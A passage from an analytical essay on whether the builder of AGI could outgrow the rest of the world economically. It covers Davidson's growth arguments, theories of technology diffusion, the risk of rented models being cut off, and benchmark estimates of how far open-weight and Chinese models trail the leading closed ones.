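where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

If two countries start with outputs of 100 and 50, and *k* is 0.0002 a year, the larger one initially grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%.

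| Years since the start | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 25 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 40 | 500 | 83 | 6 |
| 49 | 5,000 | 98 | 51 |

The ratio takes 25 years to go from 2 to 3, 15 more to reach 6, and only nine more to pass 50. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it must stop being accurate before then. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years, when the equation is least reliable.

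In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, Davidson gives a version of the argument that doesn't require infinite output. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one starts with 50% more output. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. Once output has been doubling every two years for long enough, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 2⁷ = 128 times as much as the other country, or over 99% of their combined output.

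Both versions assume that AGI makes growth accelerate, which Davidson acknowledges most economists don't expect. They also require machines that can do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel excludes such work from its definition of AGI, so its conditional median of 2050 is not an estimate of when this growth would start. If robots take longer to develop than software, the growth would start later than that.

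### Trade and self-sufficiency

The simple equation treats each country as isolated. When countries trade freely, their growth is closer to that of one large economy, so the group with the most combined output has the advantage. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it stopped trading and the other 75% kept trading among themselves, the others would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can safely stop trading with the rest.

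Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. If the United States made a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and it would produce about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

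Britain's rise is a weak precedent. It took 400 years and left Britain with less than a tenth of the world's output. Growing from 1% to 8% reduced the rest of the world's share only slightly, while growing from 25% to 73% would reduce it by nearly two-thirds. AI might cause a shift that large, but the Industrial Revolution never produced one for a single country.

A bloc of countries would not have to grow as much as a single country to outproduce the rest of the world. Davidson's footnotes put the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together they make up 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if even Australia stayed out. A bloc that needs every member would probably have to share the gains widely among them.

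No country can make everything it needs. Chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and other steps in chipmaking happen in several more countries. If the leader suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what foreign suppliers already know. Davidson supposes that this would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the same share of the total, and if that share was above half, it could still outgrow the others.

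How much the initial loss matters depends on how fast output is growing. Recovering from a fall to one-third takes

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings.

At today's pace of one doubling every 30 years or so, that would take nearly half a century. If output doubled every year, it would take about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, about seven weeks. Davidson therefore thinks a government might accept the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one because the leader's output would never need to fall.

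The weak point is the assumption that everyone loses equally. A country that gives up ASML's machines might lose far more than the Netherlands would from giving up one customer. Davidson himself argued on LessWrong that ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead, which would put it in a strong position to demand a share of the profits. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, recruit its staff, steal its data or persuade its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML already keeps important information offline and in people's heads. He expected that replacing its machines would take many months even with much better AI.

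Months could be enough time for ASML to bargain, but that time wouldn't help much if the AI leader could stop every rival from catching up, because ASML would have nobody else to deal with. Davidson called this possibility Kokotajlo's strongest argument. It means a supplier's power depends less on how hard its product is to make than on whether more than one AI company wants to buy it.

### Copying and the location of factories

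Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Inventing a technology is usually harder than adopting one, which is why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI methods have already spread this way. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a chart of how its performance rose with thinking time.

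To stop this, the government of the leading country would have to block many profitable sales as well as catch spies, because foreign companies would learn something about the technology from each sale. Anyone who can use a model online can collect its answers and train another model on them, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Companies would have little reason to cooperate. When an American company sells advanced robots to a Brazilian one, both gain, but the loss in America's future share of world output falls on the country as a whole.

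Davidson's strongest reason to expect copying is that most of the physical inputs AI would need to produce goods (factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers) are outside the United States. An AI system in California might tell workers in Germany how to use existing German machines to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Since every country with factories could make similar deals, most new production could still happen abroad even if the United States had a large lead in AI.

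The country where production happens doesn't necessarily get the profits. If a single American company controlled advanced AI, it could charge German manufacturers nearly everything they gained from using it, though the manufacturers might keep most of the gain if several companies competed for their business. The German government could tax production on its territory in either case. But American companies could also use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy their designs.

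Kokotajlo agreed that the robots would be built abroad but didn't think this would protect the countries that hosted them. European colonisers also built mines, factories and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through trade, without making the local population their equals. Davidson found the comparison "chilling". But the colonial powers had armies to enforce their claims, and a German government that could still tax, regulate or seize a factory would be in a much better position than most colonies were. The comparison is much closer if the AI leader also gains military dominance.

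They also disagreed about whether copying could keep up with AI-driven research. Kokotajlo expected human engineers to do the copying at human speed, whereas Davidson had assumed that other countries would have their own strong AI, or could rent it, and would use it to copy faster.

Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He doubts that the United States would make that effort against friendly democracies, because excluding them would make America poorer in the short run and conflict with many Americans' values. A small group that seized power might try, because obedient AI could run much of the government and economy for it. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip export controls until they outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by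 China could try the same if China led in AI.

### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

Outgrowing the rest of the world could also set a precedent that the winners regret. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, the growth equation implies that 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

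Davidson gives four reasons why the bloc might form anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. Members might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that a smaller group among them could not use to justify splitting off again. They might use AI to make binding promises to one another. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government most convincing.

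The last of these depends on the government staying in control. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the richest people in the leading country might own so much that they no longer needed the rest of the population, or the government that protects it. The gains could then stay in the country that built AGI without reaching most of its citizens.

An economic lead might not last even if copying were slow. Technology may eventually approach physical limits, and the leader would then stop growing while the others caught up. Davidson thinks a country could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage. It is unclear whether a country could claim a larger share of those resources than its share of world output. If a country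 with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of them, expanding into space would preserve its position but not improve it.

A single company has a harder task than a country, because it starts with so few physical assets. Davidson puts the world's productive capital, such as machinery and buildings, at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it would need almost nine doublings to overtake everyone else. If the company had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month:

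$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He later decided he should have started counting after AI had improved much further, which would make monthly doubling more plausible. He still said he would bet against the company. Unlike a country, though, a company could easily refuse sales that helped its competitors, so copying would be less of a problem.

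### Countries without frontier AI

Other countries could lose influence even if the builder doesn't keep all the gains. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, considers the 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer of their own. He assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers collect most of the resulting gains, and that economic and political power comes to depend on using the best AI well. He thinks most countries could then keep getting richer while their relative power steadily declined. Americans who lose their jobs can at least vote for a government that taxes the AI companies, an option that displaced workers in Portugal don't have.

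Events in 2026 showed that access can depend on the builder's government. Anthropic announced a limited release of its Mythos model in April, and the first list of approved users included no firms or governments outside the United States. When the company told the US government it wanted to expand access, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. The government later gave itself exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. It also used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

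By late May, a small group of American firms had used the best available model for two months before anyone else. Leicht warns that a permanent delay of that length could quickly compound. At ordinary growth rates, the loss would not compound. A country that always runs two months behind an economy growing at 3% a year has about 0.5% less output, however long the delay lasts. If the leading economy doubled every year, the gap would be about 11%. The warning is much more persuasive for work where a small head start decides who wins, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks or trading on financial markets. No fixed level of capability is enough in those areas, because the result depends on how good the opponent's AI is.

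Leicht also doubts that countries can rely on cheaper models that follow close behind the best ones. Training and running advanced models takes more and more compute, and the followers have less money to buy it. Some Chinese developers also appear to be moving away from publishing their models openly. Leicht is forecasting that the gap between leaders and followers will grow, and measurements of that gap are a better test of the forecast than the reasons behind it.

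Countries that lack frontier AI still face its effects. Criminals can use it against them, and foreign companies can use it to undercut their exports. A government might respond by favouring domestic AI, as public procurement rules already do in parts of Europe and East Asia. Leicht thinks this would make matters worse, because companies that had to use weaker AI would become less competitive and need protection themselves, and then so would their customers.

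He acknowledges that South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed successfully abroad. But they had young populations and room for rapid catch-up growth, and they grew faster than the countries they were rejoining. Many of today's rich countries have ageing populations and would be trying to catch up with an accelerating economy. The comparison is less discouraging for poorer countries, which can still grow by adopting existing technology. According to Brandt and Segal, 64% of the experts CFR surveyed thought poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if developers made AI much less resource-intensive. The closest answer in the questionnaire was that AI "becomes a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost", a milder condition that falling prices alone could meet.

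Leicht proposes that countries trade for access instead. They could offer American companies land, electricity and political support for data centres in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. If the United States broke such a deal, it would lose computing capacity that its companies had already paid for. Countries with military bases or important exports could bargain with those.

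He also advises them to specialise in things that become more valuable as AI improves. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes advanced chips. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers who could build what AI designs, while India produces medicines and other biotechnology. Davidson makes much the same point about physical inputs, but Leicht treats these positions as advantages that governments must work to keep. He doesn't expect any of them to be permanent, since new equipment can make old machines obsolete. A country that holds one for a decade would have money to invest in whatever becomes scarce next.

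## The case that the gains spread to most states

Earlier general-purpose technologies often did more for the countries that used them widely than for the countries that invented them. Firms in any country could rebuild their factories around electricity, for example, wherever the first generators came from. This history is the main reason to doubt that the builder of AGI could keep most of the gains, as Davidson and Leicht fear.

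### Adoption as the source of power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He opposes the *leading-sector* theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries while they are growing fastest. The usual examples are textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution, and electricity and chemicals in the second. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding argues instead that long-run growth, and with it a country's rank among the powers, comes from adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors.

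On this theory, the largest gains arrive decades after the invention, once ordinary firms in many industries have learned to use it. A country therefore needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. It also needs shared technical standards and colleges that teach what firms use, so that methods can spread easily from one industry to another.

A country that adopts a technology late can still overtake its inventor in how widely it uses it. Suppose the inventing country brings the technology into another 2% of its economy each year, while a second country starts five years later but adds 4% a year. Both reach 20% in year 10. By year 30, the second country uses the technology throughout its economy, while the inventor uses it in only 60%.

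### Britain, Germany and the United States

Ding's best-known case is the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany should have been the favourite if dominating new industries decided which economy led, because its universities led the world in chemistry and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914.

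By Ding's count, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the four industries historians usually credit for America's rise. Electricity also came too late to explain much of that rise, since electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900.

Ding gives more weight to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American armouries developed ways of making guns from standard components, and toolmakers carried those methods into sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British engineers had invented many of the original machine tools, but British industry was slower to standardise its production. The United States also trained many mechanical engineers, partly through the land-grant colleges that Congress began funding in 1862, while Britain relied more on apprenticeships.

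His other cases follow a similar pattern. In the first industrial revolution, France had the better scientific schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, and it pulled ahead. In the 1980s, Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. American businesses used computers more widely, and American universities trained far more people to program them.

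Three cases are too few to separate the effect of adoption from other differences between these countries. The United States had a huge domestic market, plenty of coal and iron ore, and millions of immigrants, and it might have overtaken Britain even with worse engineering colleges. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that inventing first was not enough than that adoption was. Ding's theory is also about which great power comes out ahead. Most states could still be left with very little if the best adopter wins, so the case for wide gains needs evidence from many more countries.

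### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, the economists Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Graphs of the number of telephones over time, relative to the size of the economy, have much the same shape in different countries. Some curves lie further to the right because telephones arrived later. This horizontal shift gives the *adoption lag*, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Other curves lie lower because the country used fewer telephones even after they had had time to spread. This vertical shift gives the *intensity of use*, which Comin and Mestieri express relative to the average Western country, after adjusting for poorer countries buying less of everything.

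| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 43 | 38% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The last column converts average logarithms from Comin and Mestieri into percentages. Across all 25 technologies, the average lag was 42 years and the average intensity of use was 47% of the Western level.

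Lags shrank everywhere, and faster in non-Western countries, but the gap in use widened. Comin and Mestieri's trend line implies that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one from 1983 only about 24% as intensively. (The table's figures for recent technologies are higher because its averages include Western countries.) The ratio of average Western income to average non-Western income also grew, from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Comin and Mestieri attribute about three-quarters of that increase to differences in how technology spread. Late arrival accounted for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and low use for most of it in the twentieth.

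The widening may be less steady than the trend line suggests. Cars and fertiliser, both more than a century old, have larger gaps than the internet does. Comin and Mestieri concede that the figures could instead reflect a single drop for technologies invented after about 1860, although a steady decline fits somewhat better. They also count Japan as Western, which exaggerates the contrast a little. Japan became rich largely by adopting foreign technology, so leaving it out of the non-Western group makes that group look worse.

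The historical record fits best with an outcome between the two positions in the AGI debate, in which a technology reaches nearly every country and a few dozen capable adopters take most of the benefit. The shrinking lags support those who expect access to spread, because inventors kept new technologies to themselves for less and less time. The gaps in use are evidence against the hope that most states will gain equally, but they don't show that the gains stayed with the inventor. Norway, Canada and New Zealand belong to the rich group although they invented few of the 25 technologies.

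More recent data are more favorable to poorer countries. In 2026, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the exercise in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They used 31 technologies, including newer digital and renewable-energy ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies that appeared before 1950 to 15 for those that appeared after 2000. Developing economies still used technology only 53% as intensively as advanced ones overall, but the gap showed signs of narrowing for the post-2000 group. I would treat that narrowing as only a hopeful sign, because the method estimates how much a country will use a technology in the long run, and these technologies have had at most 25 years to spread.

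Generative AI has spread between countries with almost no lag. According to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, because the internet was already in place. But the gap in use reappeared immediately, and low-income countries made up less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

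### Why use stays low

Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, thinks know-how is the most natural explanation for why technology use diverged between rich and poor countries. People acquire know-how by using technology. A firm that has run one generation of machines can usually see what the next is good for, while a firm that has never had any machines often can't. Each wave of technology therefore gives early adopters a larger advantage in the next. Climate and political institutions can't easily explain the divergence, because climate has hardly changed in two centuries and institutions in rich and poor countries have become more alike.

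This advantage can last a very long time. Comin and Mestieri found that countries that were ahead in a sector around 1500 set up schools to teach its skills, and that those schools helped them adopt later technologies in the same sector.

Comin is sceptical of *leapfrogging*, in which a poor country skips a stage of technology, and considers it exceptional. Many poor countries, for example, adopted mobile phones without building landlines. Developing countries have found ingenious uses for mobile phones, but rich countries have found even more. If AGI follows the same pattern, a country that has barely computerised its tax office or hospitals will gain less from it than one that computerised them in the 1990s, even if both can buy the same system at the same time.

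### From AGI to power

*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 CNAS study of US–China competition, names five mechanisms through which AGI could turn into power: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. It proposes limits on each, to bring some realism to a debate that Stokes thinks often becomes fantastical.

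Ding's history applies most directly to the growth mechanism. Even a cheap AGI adds little to output until firms reorganise around it. RAND's model of a runaway economic lead has the same requirement. In that model, better technology leads to wider use, firms learn from using it, and the income pays for more hardware. This loop would be weak in a country that built AGI but whose companies were slow to adopt it, and it could be stronger in a foreign country that adopted AGI quickly.

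The builder's influence over information abroad depends on foreigners continuing to use its system. A model that answered many of the world's questions could shape what people believe about a war or an election. But a government that objected could block it, as China blocks many American websites, or support a competing one. CNAS advises Washington to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy without needlessly restricting their choices. This advice makes sense only if those countries will have choices. Military power also takes time to build, because armed forces have to test new weapons, buy them in quantity and learn to fight with them.

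The other two mechanisms could weaken the builder. A country that deployed AGI first would probably be the first to suffer if it lost control of the system, and its rivals could learn from the accident if the damage did not spread abroad. Political effects might also begin in that country, for example if millions of people lost their jobs faster than the government could help them. CNAS recommends programmes to protect social cohesion in the United States and abroad.

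These are good reasons to doubt that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, but weaker reasons to expect the gains to spread. Economic growth requires thousands of firms to adopt AGI, but a few hundred officials could use it to run a propaganda campaign or break into foreign networks while the rest of the economy carried on as before. The long delays Ding describes may therefore protect other countries' share of world output much better than their security.

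CNAS also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that Chinese AI developers are less focused on it than those in Silicon Valley. If Ding is right and AGI is still far off, a country that concentrates on spreading useful but less capable AI would lose little and might gain. That choice could be a serious mistake if AGI arrives by 2030 and improves quickly. CNAS seems to take this possibility seriously, since it tells Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first.

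### AGI that carries out its own adoption

If Comin is right that use stays low because people lack know-how, AGI could break the historical pattern by supplying that know-how. Steam engines and computers needed engineers to install them, and AGI would be the first general-purpose technology that could do the engineering itself. A small manufacturer in Peru that had never employed a software engineer could ask the system to connect its machines, rewrite its ordering software and train its staff.

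Countries with access would benefit greatly from this, and those with the fewest engineers would gain the most. It could also undermine Ding's conclusion, because a head start matters more when adoption is fast. In the earlier example, the second country adopted the technology twice as fast as the inventor and overtook it after ten years. If both countries adopted it five times as fast, it would spread to another 10% of the inventor's economy each year and 20% of the second country's. With the same five-year head start, both would finish in year 10, and the second country would never be ahead.

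A country that starts *L* years after the inventor and adopts twice as fast catches up 2*L* years after the inventor started. It can pull ahead only if the inventor takes more than twice as long to finish adopting as the length of its head start. If the inventor took ten years to adopt AGI fully, the follower would have to start less than five years later; if it took two years, less than one year later. Ding's argument can hold even if adoption is very fast, but only if the inventor's lead is short.

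The best reply is that know-how is only one obstacle. WIPO uses fertiliser as its example of a technology that requires very little knowledge, since a farmer can spread it without understanding the chemistry. Yet in Comin and Mestieri's data, fertiliser took 43 years on average to reach a country, and average use was only 38% of the Western level, below the average for all technologies. Farmers may have lacked credit, decent roads or irrigation, or grown crops that needed less fertiliser. AGI could advise a government on how to fix its roads and banks, but parliament would still have to agree to fund the work.

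Some people will also resist, including workers who expect to lose their jobs and regulators who want evidence of safety. This resistance is much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI will spread like a normal technology. Their argument is much stronger for farming, construction and hospitals than for office work. An insurance company already has computers, electricity and digital records. It mostly lacks skilled people to reorganise the work, so AGI could plausibly cut its delay from decades to a few years.

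Countries that are good at adopting AI may keep their advantage. Generative AI is already far easier to install than a factory machine, and the countries that have adopted it fastest are not the ones developing the most advanced models, according to *Diffusion not just innovation to determine AI impact* in The Asset.

### AGI that its owner can switch off

Most of the technologies in the historical data were machines or materials that the buyer owned. Once an American factory had bought a German generator, nobody in Germany could turn it off. AGI might not be owned by its users in this way. *Sovereignty by Download*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the leading American companies keep their models' trained parameters in-house and rent out access, so the income and geopolitical leverage accumulate in the United States. The US government has already used that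 leverage once, when export controls cut off most of the world from Claude Fable 5.

Some companies want to withhold more. Anthropic supports export controls and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. It hopes these policies will give democracies a commanding lead by 2028.

When a model's owner can cut off access remotely, wide adoption is a weakness as well as a strength. A country that had rebuilt its banks, hospitals and ministries around a rented model would lose far more from a cut-off than one that had barely begun to use it, so the best adopter in Ding's account would also have the most to lose. The owner could demand a high price, or political loyalty, in return for keeping the service on.

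Governments have tried to withhold technology before, with limited success. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater memorised how the spinning machines worked, emigrated anyway in 1789, and helped start the American cotton industry. When the First World War cut off supplies of German dyes, Britain and the United States suffered shortages and then built their own dye industries.

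AI training methods can leak in much the same way, through published papers and engineers who change jobs. But no engineer can memorise a finished model's parameters, and knowing how to train one is little use without the chips. Britain and the United States also had several years to replace German dyes. If AI were speeding up its own development, a country that lost access might be much further behind by the time it had a replacement.

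Competition between suppliers protects buyers better than copying does. A supplier can cut off a customer for long only if no one else sells something nearly as good. Buyers of AI need rival sellers in order to bargain, just as ASML needs at least two AI developers that want its machines. If American and Chinese companies both offer AGI, or if someone publishes an open-weight version, a government that cuts off Brazil loses the income and drives Brazil to its rival. If only one company has AGI and nobody else is close, Brazil has to accept its terms or go without.

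## How quickly rivals match the leading models

A country that rents its AI is much safer if a second supplier is close behind the first, which is usually the case for now. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the leading closed models had four to eight months earlier. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so this gap is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States in model performance. China is much further behind in computing capacity, which limits how widely it can use its models.

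### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

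The four-month delay depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would lengthen the delay to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so on the stricter test K2.6 was at least five months behind.

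Epoch also found that the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the four-month estimate is generous to rivals.

The index probably understates the delay. It leaves out private benchmarks, where open-weight models tend to do worse, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also leaves out models without enough public test results, and the leading companies don't always release their best work.

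Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The average delay for open-weight models in those years was shorter, probably in part because Meta, an American company, published some of the best ones.

### Tests of hacking skill

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute, which is part of the British government, tested two Chinese models in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like those from five months earlier.

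The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found a delay of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing.

AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. They also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds in them might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly. The most important limit is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched were released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that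 AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which tested Moonshot's new model. In a simulated cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a test with 41 real software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

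In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened again since the summer, but it gives little support to the idea that the gap is still closing.

### Public and private tests

The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by half a year. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not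 pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives eight, which matches CAISI's. Some of the difference between public and private results may not be real, because private testers may use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score.

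Other comparisons make China look much closer. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. But a small gap in scores can correspond to a long delay, especially on tests that several models have nearly mastered. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A week later, the British and American testers found K3 far behind the leaders at hacking. People may like a model's answers as much as a leading model's even though it can't finish a long technical job.

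| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
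| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures give the age of the closed model that a follower has matched, not the time the follower will take to match today's best model, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* That time has to be forecast, and it depends on future chips, staff and methods.

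SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap opens and closes in cycles. One company makes a new method work, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and jumps ahead until the others work out what it did and catch up. If AGI comes from such a breakthrough, the leader's advantage would be largest just after AGI arrives, and an average from quieter periods would understate it. The gap may already be growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

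### Published research and hiring

Once a company has shown that something works, its rivals know it is worth attempting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. By Epoch's rough estimate, DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute.

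A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also leaves followers with most of the cost of research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders can also copy followers, and open-weight models are especially easy to study.

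Hiring also moves knowledge in both directions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing share of them stay there to work. China has plenty of people who can understand a new method quickly, so it probably doesn't need to hire many researchers away from American companies.

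### Training on a leader's answers

The best evidence for a large leak concerns distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to 80,000 Hours, China's shortage of compute should put its models about 13 months behind, but the real delay is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap, as much as quadrupling Chinese companies' chip supply would.

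These numbers imply a simple rule. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which is four doublings. If those four doublings account for 13 months, each is worth

13 / log₂(16) = 3.25 months,

and a fourfold increase in chips would save 6.5 months. On the same rule, completely stopping distillation would return the delay to about 13 months. That is too neat to rely on, since companies that could no longer copy would put more effort into other methods.

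Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times, but not by ten times, which is roughly how far many Chinese companies trail the leaders in compute. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

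A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Followers also need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well on many kinds of task. Distillation is therefore very good for catching up with the leading models but does little to help a follower overtake them.

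### Stolen models and falling costs

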